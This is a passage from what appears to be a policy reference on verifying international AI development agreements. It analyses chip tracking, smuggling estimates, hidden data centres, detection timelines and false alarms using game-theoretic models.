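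The method could still be useful if inspectors counted flagged chips instead of reacting to each one. If 0.6% of windows of honest use look wrong, about 600 of the 100,000 chips would appear suspicious at any moment, give or take 25 if the errors are independent. A training run on 1,000 chips would raise the count to nearly 1,600. But the errors may not be independent. A software update could change the current of every chip at once and make the count jump at a site that had done nothing wrong.

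The check also depends on a good recording of permitted work. With one incomplete recording, the program signaled an alarm for 99.97% of the time the chip was idle, so an inspector would notice the fault at once. With another flawed recording, it missed all 188 episodes and raised no alarm on permitted work. Kimpson suggests that inspectors regularly run known training as a control. The working monitor flagged all of this training and the faulty one flagged 0.17% of it, though this kind of control does not expose every fault.

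Meters on a whole data centre are simpler to install, but they show less. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) set its decision rules to wrongly flag 1% of ordinary inference. When user requests arrived in regular pulses, the power use resembled training, and the rules classified every recording of inference as training. If one honest workload in fifty had such a rhythm, the false-alarm rate would rise from 1% to 3%. Weeks of monitoring would average out random errors but not these, because such workloads look like training every time.

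As *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* points out, a failed check does not come with a label that gives its cause, which could be an attempt to cheat, a hardware fault or a mistake in the checking software. It recommends testing any system beforehand to learn which false positives are typical and where they come from. (How governments have handled findings that stayed ambiguous is a matter for a later section.)

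### Finding what a party did not declare

Random checks of declared data centres cannot detect an undeclared one. The main reason to think inspectors could find one is that large-scale AI needs so much equipment. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) gives this reason for monitoring computing instead of data or algorithms, and reports that the computing used for frontier training has doubled roughly every six months for a decade.

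Scher and Thiergart estimate that 100,000 H100s need about 130 megawatts of power. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* examined what commercial satellite images show of sites that use at least 50 to 100 megawatts. Analysts can recognise the large halls, cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and substations, and can date the construction by comparing images. In two case studies, in the United Arab Emirates and in Memphis, Tennessee, the images did not match what the companies had announced. But the images can't show the chips, and smaller data centres may occupy ordinary buildings. The study examined known sites, so it does not measure how often analysts would miss a hidden one.

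A site with 10,000 H100s would draw about 13 megawatts, well below the range of that study. Seventeen H100s, enough to break the MIRI draft's limit on unmonitored chips, draw about 22 kilowatts, roughly as much as ten electric kettles. Harack and colleagues conclude that satellites and intelligence let a state see another's activities in broad outline, such as its investment in chips and power, but not reliably what its computers are doing.

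Inspectors could instead count the chips that manufacturers have made and subtract those with a known owner. *How to Catch a GPU* traces 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips produced so far to the company that owns them. The review estimates that much of the remaining 4.5 million is traceable too, which would leave about a million unaccounted for. This is its rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster. The practical limit is lower, because a million H100s would need about 1.3 gigawatts, more than a typical nuclear reactor supplies, and would be hard to hide in one place. According to the review, a site with 100,000 H100s would be difficult to conceal but can't be ruled out.

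Scher and Thiergart think that tracking chips is more reliable than searching for buildings, partly because only a few companies can make advanced chips.

### What chip smuggling shows

Export controls provide a partial test of how well outsiders can track chips. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and smugglers have evaded the restrictions.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about a third of China's computing power and 3% of the world's. Indictments and press investigations point to nearly 300,000 diverted or missing H100-equivalents, though most of these allegations have not been proven in court.

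To estimate total smuggling from the known cases, Epoch AI had to assume what share of the total had been detected. Its central figure is 25%, with a 90% range from 10% to 80% (a footnote to the same report gives 10% to 60%). It based this figure partly on tax evasion, where authorities detect about 25%, and corporate fraud, where they detect about 33%. The 25% is therefore a judgement, and Epoch AI names it as the main source of uncertainty in its estimate from diverted shipments.

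Other researchers' totals are similar. Aqib Zakaria of the newsletter ChinaTalk estimated 452,000 H100-equivalents through 2025 (interval 194,000 to 1.3 million). For 2024 alone, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimated 140,000 chips (interval 20,000 to 800,000). CNAS (2025) also counted 132 listings for restricted chips in Chinese online marketplaces. The stock that sellers reported implied about 100,000 H100s in total, though CNAS calls these data patchy and probably unreliable.

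The agreement between these estimates is weaker evidence than it looks, because Zakaria built on the CNAS estimate and Epoch AI adopted part of its method. Customs records are a more independent check. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of such exports to China. The gap is consistent with about $3 billion of smuggled chips.

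The 25% is a share of chips, not the probability of detecting a secret AI project. A project that needs several shipments could be discovered through any one of them. If each of four shipments had an independent 25% chance of discovery, inspectors would have a 68% chance of discovering at least one. They would then have evidence of smuggling, but they might still not know where the chips went. The comparison is also imperfect because the smugglers were mostly private traders. A government could protect its own project better, but an agreement would also give inspectors powers that customs officers lack.

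### How much could stay hidden

Plan A depends on governments declaring their large data centres, which it claims hold about 99% of AI-relevant computing (Rodriguez and Cox 2026, summarising an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project). Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that the parties would still have to trust each other's initial declarations. He adds that, by Plan A's own assessment, many essential verification systems do not yet exist.

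Even if the 99% is right, the remaining 1% is about 220,000 H100-equivalents, since Epoch AI's figures imply a world total of about 22 million. Most of these chips presumably belong to universities and small companies that are not hiding anything. All 220,000 working together could pass 10²⁴ FLOP in about an hour and a quarter.

The AI Futures Project also estimates that China could acquire between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI-relevant computing without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. This assumes that China starts diverting chips a year before the deal and that the United States enforces its rules competently. In one branch of the scenario, a secret project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents in a world with about 200 million. Members of the AI Futures Project think inspectors would very probably find a secret project of that size. All of these numbers are judgements based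 on a model with uncertain inputs.

Whether 500,000 hidden chips would matter depends on what everyone else is allowed to do. Under Plan A, open projects keep growing, and a secret one with 1/400 of the world's computing would fall steadily behind unless it obtained better algorithms. Under a ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP, the same secret project could pass the limit in about half an hour while its rivals stayed below it. A stricter agreement makes each hidden chip more valuable to a cheater, so it needs better detection of undeclared sites.

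### People who know about the project

A secret data centre needs engineers, builders and managers, any of whom might talk. The sampling formula applies to them too. If, for illustration, each of 1,000 people has an independent 0.1% chance of telling an inspector within a year, the project has a 63% chance of being exposed. With 100 people, the chance is under 10%. Baker and colleagues describe whistleblower programmes as relatively simple and ready to use, but say their effectiveness is unclear because it depends on how many people know and how loyal they are. They consider the effectiveness of interviews and intelligence work similarly unclear.

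Past nuclear programs give some idea of how hidden projects come to light. Iraq worked secretly on enriching uranium for about ten years while IAEA inspectors visited its declared sites, and the inspectors learned the extent of the work only after the Gulf War of 1991. An Iranian opposition group publicly exposed the enrichment plant at Natanz in 2002, about two years after construction began. Syria spent about six years on a reactor that Israel destroyed in 2007, before any inspector had seen it. In North Korea, by contrast, samples that inspectors took at declared facilities in 1992 contradicted the government's account of how much plutonium it had made.

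In these cases inspectors were good at checking what a state showed them, but governments, exiles and wars exposed most of what it hid. The record probably makes detection look better than it was, because it leaves out programmes that nobody has discovered. There have also been false alarms, most famously the American claims before the 2003 invasion that Iraq still had weapons of mass destruction.

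In 2023, Mauricio Baker reviewed the history of nuclear verification for lessons about AI. He concluded that preparation, including secure ways to check chips and an initial inspection system that states could extend quickly, could reduce the foreseeable problems to a level that nuclear arms control had managed. Panda (2026), in *Trust, but P(verify)*, draws from the same history the lesson that good verification avoids worst-case thinking, whereas Harack and colleagues deliberately plan for the worst case. The worst case deserves more weight for AI if a small hidden project could bring a large gain, and less if such a project would merely fall behind.

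### Combining several kinds of evidence

A party that wants to cheat needs only one way to do it. Suppose inspectors would catch a violation at a declared data centre with a probability of 95%, and a hidden data centre with a probability of 25%. A government that knows this will build a hidden one, so the relevant detection probability is 25%, below Gan's threshold of 32%. Raising the 95% to 99% would not change the government's choice. All four tasks that Baker and colleagues list must therefore work, because the one that inspectors do worst limits the system.

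A hidden project may, however, be slower and smaller than a violation at a large declared site, and so worth less to the cheater. With *C* at 2.5 and *R* at 1.0, a detection probability of 25% is enough to deter cheating if the hidden project's *T* is no more than 3.0. Measures that keep hidden projects small, such as controls on chips, can therefore make up for some weakness in the search.

Within each task, several kinds of evidence can reinforce one another. Baker and colleagues describe six "layers":

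- security features built into AI chips
- devices that intercept the data passing between chips
- sensors that measure power use and similar signals
- whistleblower programmes
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence

They call the six layers largely independent and think any one of them, fully developed, could verify compliance by itself. But they expect that a determined party could get around the technical layers until research makes substantial progress. They don't estimate the probability that any layer would detect a violation.

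Suppose, for illustration, that each layer catches 40% of violations. Two independent layers would miss 0.6 × 0.6, or 36%, and catch 64%. The table also accounts for false alarms. It assumes that each layer wrongly accuses an honest party 5% of the time and that an alarm from any layer ends the agreement.

| Number of layers | Detection (*p*) | False alarms (*q*) | Chance that the agreement survives if both parties comply | Largest *T* deterred |
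|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 5% | 90% | 3.4 |
| 2 | 64% | 10% | 81% | 4.8 |
| 3 | 78% | 14% | 74% | 7.0 |
| 6 | 95% | 26% | 54% | 24.6 |

If inspectors act on any alarm, six layers deter even a party with a *T* of 20, but the agreement has only slightly better than an even chance of surviving one inspection period. If inspectors act only when at least two of the six layers raise an alarm, detection falls to 77% and false alarms to 3%. The agreement then deters parties with a *T* of up to 7.2 and has a 94% chance of surviving the period. That is slightly better deterrence than three layers provide when inspectors act on any alarm, with less than a quarter of the false alarms.

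A competent government would try to hide a project from every layer at once. Suppose it can protect one secret project in five so well that no layer has any chance of finding it, and each layer catches half of the rest. Each layer alone still catches 40% of projects, but six layers together catch 79%, instead of the 95% they would catch if they failed independently. Adding more layers could not raise the figure above 80%. Some of the six are likely to share weaknesses, since whistleblowers and interviews both depend on the same employees being willing to talk. Before counting a new layer as added protection, a treaty designer should ask whether it could catch a project that had escaped the others.

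## How quickly a violation must be found

The detection probabilities so far had no deadline, but an inspector who uncovers a secret AI project after it has given its owner a decisive lead is too late to do anything about it. The response window is the time from the start of cheating until a response would come too late. A cheater whose project is discovered after the window closes still gets *T*, the payoff from undetected cheating, so late discovery deters no better than no discovery.

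The inspectors in the first section's example have a 10% chance of noticing a violation each month, so they would catch 72% of violations within a year but only 27% within three months. The three-month rate is below the 32% needed to deter a party with Gan's payoffs.

Late detection can deter offences such as tax fraud, but it may not deter a breakout from an AI agreement. A tax office that discovers a fraud after five years can still collect the money, because the fraudster has not become stronger than the tax office. A government that breaks out could become powerful enough to refuse any punishment.

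Detection must also leave enough time to respond. A 1989 American government paper on verifying START, the treaty on long-range nuclear weapons then under negotiation, separated three tasks: collecting information, judging how much the cheating mattered strategically, and taking countermeasures in time. Gan cites the paper and argues that a paused country keeps its lead only if it can detect a rival's secret advance and restart its own development in less time than the rival needs to catch up.

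### How long the window is

Gan calculates how long a country six months behind the leader would take to catch up. The follower advances through its own research and by picking up ideas from the leader, or diffusion. Diffusion closes a fixed share of the gap each month, so it slows as the gap narrows. Closing the last part of the gap depends on the follower's own research, which is slow. A leader that stops therefore stays ahead for longer than its lead suggests.

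Write *G* for the gap, *a* for the speed of the follower's own research and δ for the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month. If these speeds are constant, the follower catches a halted leader in

ln(1 + δ*G*/*a*)/δ months.

If diffusion supplies about four fifths of the follower's initial progress, the time to respond is twice the lead, so a six-month lead gives 12 months. Both figures are the AI Futures Project's judgements. Nobody has measured the share due to diffusion. It is the value that makes the two figures consistent, which is 81% in the full model, where research accelerates.

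The window then shrinks, because the pause in this model freezes capabilities but not the supply of chips. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months and that research speed grows with its square root, so research speed doubles every year. A secret project that starts a year into the pause faces the same gap but begins with twice the research speed, so it catches up in 8.6 months. One that starts after two years needs only 5.7. An inspector who tracked only the visible gap would not notice the window shrinking. A rule that violations must be found within ten months would be good enough at the start of the pause but too slow a year later.

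These figures rest on two important assumptions. The first is that the cheater secretly runs its whole normal research programme, which it could hardly do outside its declared data centres. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* reports the AI Futures Project's estimate that inspectors could track down 98.5% of existing chips. A cheater confined to untracked chips would take longer to catch up. If it had 1% of the follower's computing, a calculation from Gan's equations gives a catch-up time of about 25 months at the start of the pause, instead of 12. Good inspection of declared sites therefore allows more time to find a violation and makes finding it more likely.

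The other assumption is that a response comes too late once the follower has passed the paused leader. In Gan's simulation, a follower that cheats from the first day of a 36-month pause does pass the leader. But it then has nobody to copy, and its own research runs at about 13% of the leader's speed. If the leader restarts on schedule, it is still the first to build AI that surpasses human experts in every field, in month 39.6. A 12-month window therefore makes sense if even a temporary lead is dangerous, for instance because the follower could use it militarily. If all that mattered was who built expert-surpassing AI first, this follower would gain nothing decisive by cheating.

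### What timely detection costs

In Gan's game, findings arrive at random at an average rate of *m* per month. The chance that none arrives within a window of *w* months is e^(−*mw*), so the detection probability that counts is 1 − e^(−*mw*). Putting this into the static deterrence condition, with no false alarms, gives

*m* ≥ ln((*T* − *R*)/(*C* − *R*))/*w*.

With the usual payoffs, the logarithm is 0.383. For a window of 12 months, inspectors must then find a secret project at a rate of 0.032 a month. At that rate they take 31 months on average to find it, but they have a 32% chance of finding it within the window.

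The nuclear cases in the last section suggest that even this modest rate is hard to achieve against hidden projects. The projects in Iraq, Syria and Iran came to light after about six years on average. Inspectors who found hidden AI projects at that pace would catch about 15% within 12 months, and would need a window of about 28 months to deter cheating. This estimate is weak because it rests on only three cases and leaves out any programme that is still secret.

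Monitoring also costs money. Each country pays η*m*, where η is the cost of raising the rate of findings by one a month. It joins only if *C* − η*m* is at least *R*, so the most it will accept is

*m* ≤ (*C* − *R*)/η.

Gan sets η at 27, which gives a limit of 0.056 findings a month. At the start of the pause, the required monitoring already uses up 0.86 of the 1.5 that mutual restraint is worth to each country. The two limits on *m* meet at a critical window of 6.9 months, and the follower's window shrinks to that length in month 18.9.

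| Month of the pause | Response window (months) | Findings needed per month | Average time to a finding (months) | Value of the agreement after monitoring costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 31 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 0.037 | 27 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | 22 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 19 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 15 | 0.70 |

An open race is worth 1.0. At month 24 inspectors could still deter cheating, but both countries would rather race than pay for it.

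At this monitoring cost, the countries can afford enough inspection to make cheating unprofitable, but not enough to make it likely to fail. To keep a breakout's chance of success at 10% from the start, inspectors would need 0.19 findings a month, which would cost 5.2, more than three times what restraint is worth. The highest rate of findings that the countries would pay for catches 49% of breakouts.

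No evidence supports the figure of 27. Gan presents month 18.9 as a result of the chosen inputs, not a forecast. Growth in computing shrinks the window whatever the monitoring costs, but when the window becomes too short depends on the payoffs and on η.

### Cheaper monitoring, equal rivals and shared safety research

Gan recalculates the last supportable month, changing one input at a time. In this game both countries agree to a pause of 36 months.

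| Change | Last month in which the agreement can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| The leader needs one month to restart | 14.8 |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Computing doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Diffusion supplies 41% of the follower's progress instead of 81% | 2.5 |
| The follower has as much computing as the leader and is six months behind | Never |
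| Both countries do the same safety research | 25.5 |

Halving the cost of monitoring has the largest effect. After month 31.8, the pause is scheduled to end before a cheater could catch up, so the agreement in effect lasts until the temptation to cheat is gone. A one-month delay in a country's own restart shortens the agreement by four months, so an emergency plan for resuming development may help as much as a better sensor.

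The window is shorter between countries that are more alike. A follower that depends less on diffusion doesn't slow down as it approaches the leader. With as much computing power as the leader, it closes a six-month gap in 4.4 months, and inspectors need about 2.7 times as many findings to deter it. No agreement between the two can start unless monitoring is cheaper. If monitoring cost half as much, a window of 3.45 months would be enough.

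If the countries are also equal in capability, a cheater is ahead from the first day it cheats, and the window as defined so far is zero. Gan then asks how large a lead the cheater needs for it to be decisive, measured in months of full-speed progress from the start of the takeoff period (from AI that automates programming to AI that surpasses human experts). If six months is enough, an agreement never works. If the cheater needs 12 months, the agreement can hold until month 12.4, and if it needs all 18 months of the takeoff period, the agreement can hold until month 22.8.

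An uneven balance of power also makes a pause harder to sustain. If the leader expects 55% of strategic control in a race instead of 50%, the last month falls from 18.9 to 10.8, because the follower gains less from restraint and more from cheating. The best partners for a pause would therefore have similar stakes but different capabilities, so that each has time to react. The model sets lead and stakes separately, but a country with a clear lead will usually expect to win more, so the two conditions are hard to combine.

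Shared safety research helps by making cooperation more valuable. If the agreement commits the follower to as much safety research as the leader does, and inspectors check this too, the simulated chance of catastrophe over a 36-month pause falls by about a third, from 2.3% to 1.6%. Gan applies the same cut to the game's 10% risk under mutual restraint, which raises *C* from 2.5 to 2.6 and lowers the critical window to 5.4 months. The agreement then lasts 6.6 months longer. The extra inspections offset some of that gain, and they cancel all of it if they raise the cost of monitoring by 27%. Each step is plausible, but the cut comes from a simulation and the 10% risk is an assumption, so the result shows only the direction and rough size of the effect.

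### When a country would not restart

The calculation assumes that a country that discovers cheating in time will resume its own development. It will do so only if *R* is greater than *S*, a comparison Gan breaks down into gains and losses. Restarting recovers a half share of strategic control, worth 2 if the country survives the race. The probability of survival is 0.6, so the expected gain is 1.2. Active development lowers the country's payoff by 0.6 compared with waiting. It also raises the risk of catastrophe from 20% to 40%, which lowers the payoff by another 0.2 because survival is worth 1. The losses total 0.8, so the country does better by restarting.

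The margin is small. With the other values unchanged, a country would rather wait if it thought a race had more than about a 53% chance of ending in catastrophe, or if it valued survival at more than 3. Faster detection would not deter a cheater who knew this. This is the problem, described earlier, of the inspecting country that will not accuse.

In Gan's scenario, the threat to restart is not believable at first. The simulation assumes higher risks than the game, with an 80% chance of catastrophe if a race begins at the start of the pause. At that risk, the leader would let a cheater go ahead, so no amount of monitoring deters cheating. Safety research during the pause gradually makes a race less deadly, and the threat becomes believable after 6.1 months. Monitoring becomes too expensive after 10.4 months. An agreement can hold between those dates, but how the parties would get through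 the first six months still needs explaining.

If racing is less dangerous, with a 28% risk, the country would be willing to restart from the first day. But avoiding a race is then worth less, and at the baseline cost of monitoring the agreement fails almost at once. At half that cost it lasts 5.3 months. The 18.9 months in the main example therefore depend on a favourable middle level of risk, where a race is worth avoiding but the threat to restart it is still credible.

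### Adding false alarms

Gan notes that the model omits false findings, among other things that could make an agreement harder. The extension below, made for this reference, estimates how much harder false findings would make it.

Let false alarms arrive at a rate of *f* per month, counting those against either country, and let any alarm restart the race. The countries review the agreement every *b* months, and neither gets the full value of restraint unless the whole block passes without an alarm. The chance of that is e^(−*fb*) if both comply, so an honest country expects

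*R* + e^(−*fb*)(*C* − *R*).

A country that cheats at the start of the block needs only *w* quiet months. During that time, true findings arrive at rate *m*, and false alarms continue as before. The cheater expects

*R* + e^(−(*m*+*f*)*w*)(*T* − *R*).

Complying pays if the first amount is at least as large as the second. Taking logarithms gives

*mw* ≥ ln((*T* − *R*)/(*C* − *R*)) + *f*(*b* − *w*).

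The last term is new and accounts for false alarms. They weaken deterrence because an honest country has to avoid them for the whole block, while a cheater has to avoid them only until it has won. The two effects would cancel if the window were as long as the block, but the shorter the window, the more false alarms favour the cheater.

False alarms also make the agreement worth less, so the countries will pay for less monitoring. The upper limit on *m* falls to e^(−*fb*)(*C* − *R*)/η. The two limits now meet at a critical window of

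(ln((*T* − *R*)/(*C* − *R*)) + *fb*) / (e^(−*fb*)(*C* − *R*)/η + *f*).

With one false alarm in ten years and a review every 12 months, *fb* is 0.1 and the critical window is 0.483/0.0586, or 8.2 months. The follower's window reaches that length in about month 13.4, so one false alarm per decade shortens the agreement by more than five months.

| Average time between false alarms | Critical window (months) | Last month in which the agreement can hold |
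|---|---|---|
| No false alarms | 6.9 | 18.9 |
| 20 years | 7.6 | 16.0 |
| 10 years | 8.2 | 13.4 |
| 5 years | 9.4 | 9.1 |
| 3 years | 10.6 | 4.8 |
| 2 years | 11.7 | 0.9 |

The agreement cannot start if false alarms come more often than about once every 22 months. In the best laboratory test from the last section, the power monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours on one chip. A rate of one false alarm in ten years is about 10,000 times lower, and it has to cover every site in two countries.

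The result depends on how far ahead the parties look. A government that expects to lose the value of the whole 36-month pause if an alarm ends it early would set *b* at 36 at the beginning. One false alarm in ten years then raises the critical window to 13.8 months, longer than the 12 available, and the agreement fails from the start. Halving the cost of monitoring reduces the critical window to 7.5 months. A short review block makes false alarms less harmful only if each completed block gives the parties something they keep, such as a year of safety research.

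So far *f* has stayed the same however closely inspectors monitor. In practice, closer monitoring would probably produce more false alarms as well as more true ones. Suppose that *f* is always a quarter of *m*, which at the start of the pause amounts to about one false alarm in ten years. As the window shrinks, inspectors raise *m*, and false alarms rise in proportion. The last supportable month then falls to about 11.4. Once the window is shorter than 2.4 months, no amount of monitoring deters cheating, because raising *m* hurts an honest party more than a cheater.

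### Waiting for news that a rival has stopped

In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study delays in learning that a rival has complied, rather than delays in finding a violation. Each of two firms develops a dangerous technology until it decides to stop, after which it can never restart. The risk of disaster lasts as long as either firm is still developing. When one stops, the other learns of it after a random delay. A firm that has heard nothing therefore can't tell whether its rival is still developing or has already stopped.

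Stopping first is expensive during the delay, because the rival pulls ahead and the risk of disaster continues. Let *r* be the rate at which firms discount the future, α the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profits, β the rate at which its rival's progress lowers them, and λ the rate at which disaster arrives during the race. In the paper's worked example, news must arrive at a rate of at least

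*r*α/(λ − α + β).

If detection is slower than a certain threshold, there is an equilibrium in which both firms race until disaster strikes. If it is faster, both eventually stop in every equilibrium. Each would still rather stop second, so they continue past the point where they would have stopped with perfect information. When detection is fast, this overshoot is roughly proportional to the average detection delay.

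With *r* at 0.1, α at 0.5, β at 0.25 and λ at 1, the example allows an average delay of up to 15 periods, even though disaster arrives after one period on average. Stopping together is worth ten periods' profit and racing forever only about 1.2, so a chance of around 5% that the rival will learn of the stop and follow is enough to make stopping worthwhile. If λ falls to 0.55, the longest tolerable delay drops to six periods. Greater danger thus makes slow monitoring more acceptable here, whereas it can destroy the threat to restart in Gan's model.

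The two models disagree because the firms in *Racing to Ruin* don't need a threat to make them stop. When the danger is this high, a firm that knows its rival has stopped prefers to stop too. This is Katzke and Futerman's trust dilemma, in which monitoring only has to reassure each side that the other has stopped. A designer who believes that governments see AI this way can accept detection that takes years, but one who thinks a government would use a lead should plan for detection within months, the timescale in Gan's model.

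Faster news that a rival has stopped can even do harm. Fudenberg and Koh add the possibility that the rival is a type that never stops. Rational firms might agree to stop on the same day, but if confirmation is quick, each is tempted to keep going until it has seen the other stop. In one case, where the odds that the rival is rational are 0.09 to 1, stopping together is an equilibrium until the news rate passes about 0.43 per period. Every equilibrium is then a race to disaster until the rate reaches about 1.79, when stopping first becomes worthwhile.

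Odds of 0.09 to 1 mean that a firm sees only an 8% chance that its rival would ever stop. With the paper's parameters, the harmful effect appears only when that chance is between about 7% and 12%. The finding is therefore a weak argument against fast monitoring, but it is a fair warning that a pause may be hard to start, because each side will want to see the other's data centres go idle first.

The model leaves out much that matters to a treaty. Firms cannot restart after stopping, so it covers neither a breakout from an existing pause nor the response to a breakout. Fudenberg and Koh expect that if firms could resume, the threat of doing so might support an earlier stop, and they are working on that case. The model also assumes that any news that arrives is true.

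### Capabilities hidden until release

In their September paper on when firms pace themselves, Fudenberg and Koh let firms change speed at any time. Because companies often use new models internally before releasing them, they also consider a version in which each firm's progress stays hidden for a fixed period, the lag, until it releases the product. Both firms begin by advancing only as fast as safety does. If one secretly speeds up, the other finds out after the lag and races from then on. Both are then moving at top speed, so the rival can never close the cheater's lead, which equals the lag multiplied by the difference between top speed and the safe speed.

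The effect of a detection lag depends on how risky it is to get ahead of safety. If the risk is low, pacing is unstable however short the lag. If it is high, pacing is stable at any lag, because being ahead is not worth the risk. In between, pacing is stable only up to a certain lag, at which the temporary advantage of cheating equals the loss from the race that follows. Racing by both firms is also an equilibrium at every lag, as in Gan's game.

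A numerical example, calculated for this reference from the paper's formula, illustrates the middle range. It assumes that safety advances at half the top speed of development and that firms discount the future at 10% a year. A year at top speed raises a firm's own profits by 65% and cuts its rival's by 36%. If disaster strikes at a rate of 5% a year whenever capabilities are ahead of safety, the longest lag at which pacing works is about 1.4 years. The limit rises to 3.8 years at a rate of 10% and 12 years at 20%. Below 2.5% pacing fails at any lag, and at 25% or more it works at any lag. In this example, whether pacing works depends more on the estimated danger than on the speed of disclosure.

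These lags are much longer than the windows in Gan's example, mainly because cheating in this model never gives a firm the power to dictate terms to its rival. The cheater only earns higher profits until disaster strikes. That is a reasonable description of two companies under the same government, but it leaves out the main fear between two states, which is that one will gain that power over the other. The model also assumes that safety advances at the same rate whatever the firms do, that monitoring costs nothing, and that the firms have identical profits and prospects.

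Fudenberg and Koh conclude that an embedded evaluator who tracks internal models, such as the testing organisation METR, would shorten the time between a firm's progress and its rivals' discovery of it, and so widen the range of cases in which firms can pace themselves. This gives Amodei's proposal for standing outside access a clear purpose, which is to let rivals learn of progress without waiting for a release. But the evaluator's reports would have to be accurate. In the equilibrium that sustains pacing in the middle range, a firm that sees any sign of a departure races from then on, so one mistaken report would permanently end restraint between two honest firms.

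## How mistaken punishment can break an agreement, and how to limit it

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms respond to any sign of cheating by racing forever. Parties that review their agreement every few months could respond more mildly by suspending the limits for a while and then restoring them. Economists study such arrangements as repeated games with imperfect monitoring, in which the same parties interact over many periods and each sees only a noisy signal of what the other did. Because the signal is noisy, honest parties are sometimes punished, and how much they lose depends heavily on the rule they follow after an alarm.

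### Price wars that nobody caused

The standard model, from Green and Porter's *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (1984), describes a cartel of firms that agree to restrict output to keep prices high. Each firm can observe the market price but not what the others produce. The price falls if a firm overproduces, but also if customers buy less. The firms therefore agree on a trigger price. When the market price drops below it, they all return to ordinary competition for a fixed number of periods, then resume restricting output.

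If the trigger price and the length of the price war are well chosen, no firm overproduces, because the extra sales are worth less than the added risk of a price war. Price wars still break out, because a drop in demand sometimes pushes the price below the trigger. Each firm joins in even though it knows the others have kept to the agreement, because holding back while the others compete would only lose it sales. If firms ignored low prices, overproducing would carry no risk and the cartel would collapse.

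In this model, repeated price wars keep a cartel together, though economists had usually taken them as a sign that it kept falling apart. Green and Porter thought that American railways in the 1880s might be an example. They gave figures close to an estimate for that industry, with a 2.5% chance each week that a price war starts and ten weeks of fighting when it does. Such a cartel fights about once a year and cooperates four fifths of the time.

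Later evidence on the railways is mixed. In a 1994 study, summarised in *Collusion as Public Monitoring Becomes Noisy* (Aoyagi and Fréchette, 2009), Glenn Ellison found events that set off the price wars. But he also estimated that the threat of price wars was too weak to deter cheating, and he found signs of secret price cuts, which the model rules out.

Under a rule like the cartel's, parties to an AI agreement could suspend the limits after an alarm without believing it. O'Neill doubted that a government would accuse a partner it thought innocent, but this rule would not require an accusation, since each side races only because it expects the other to. However, both sides would be better off if they agreed to overlook the alarm, and two governments can talk to each other. If they always agree to overlook alarms, the rule deters nobody.

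### How long a suspension should last

Under a treaty version of the cartel's rule, the parties comply until there is an alarm, race for *N* periods, then comply again. The losses from this rule can be calculated. The calculations in this section are original to this reference unless a source is named.

Let *g* be each party's gain per period from mutual restraint, relative to a race, which is worth 0. A party that cheats for one period gains an extra *h* in that period. The discount factor δ is the value today of a benefit worth 1 in the next period. Each period, the chance of an alarm is *q* if both parties comply and *p* if one cheats, and both parties see the same alarm.

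Write *V* for the value of the agreement to an honest party at the start of a period of restraint. The party gets *g* now. With probability 1 − *q* there is no alarm, and it is in the same position one period later. With probability *q* there is a race, and it returns to that position after *N* further periods. So

*V* = *g* + δ(1 − *q*)*V* + *q*δ^(*N*+1)*V*,

which gives

*V* = *g*/(1 − δ(1 − *q*) − *q*δ^(*N*+1)).

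Cheating for one period brings *h* and raises the chance of an alarm by *p* − *q*. An alarm costs the party the difference between continuing now and continuing after *N* periods, so compliance pays if

*h* ≤ δ(*p* − *q*)(1 − δ^*N*)*V*.

With *g* = 1, *h* = 0.5, δ = 0.95 and *p* = 50%, the agreement would be worth 1/(1 − 0.95), or 20, if there were no false alarms. If *q* is 5%, one period of racing after an alarm is too short to deter cheating, but two are enough. With two periods, the agreement is worth 18.3, so false alarms reduce its value by 8.5%. If the first alarm ended the agreement for good, they would reduce it by 49%.

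| False alarms per period (*q*) | Shortest race that deters cheating | Value lost with that race | Value lost if the first alarm ends the agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2 periods | 2% | 16% |
| 5% | 2 periods | 8.5% | 49% |
| 10% | 2 periods | 16% | 66% |
| 20% | 3 periods | 35% | 79% |
| 30% | 15 periods | 75% | 85% |

Above a *q* of about 32%, no race is long enough.

A short race helps because it is no harsher than deterrence requires. To deter cheating, an alarm must lead to a loss of at least *h*/(*p* − *q*) for a party, and an honest party suffers that loss with probability *q*. The expected loss from false alarms is therefore at least *qh*/(*p* − *q*) per period, or *h*/(*p*/*q* − 1). This minimum depends on the inspections only through *p*/*q*, the likelihood ratio of an alarm.

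In the one-shot agreement of the earlier sections, deterrence required that cheaters seldom get a clean report, so when the prize for cheating was large, inspectors had to accuse on weak evidence. When parties meet repeatedly, they can make up for a low detection probability by racing for longer after an alarm, but nothing makes up for alarms that are weak evidence of cheating. Suppose, as before, that cheating shifts the evidence by two standard deviations. If inspectors raise an alarm at a score of 2, they catch half of all cheats, a two-period race is enough to deter cheating, and false alarms reduce the agreement's value by about 4%. If they wait for a score of 3, they catch only 16% of cheats, but a four-period race is enough to deter cheating and false alarms reduce the agreement's value by less than 0.5%.

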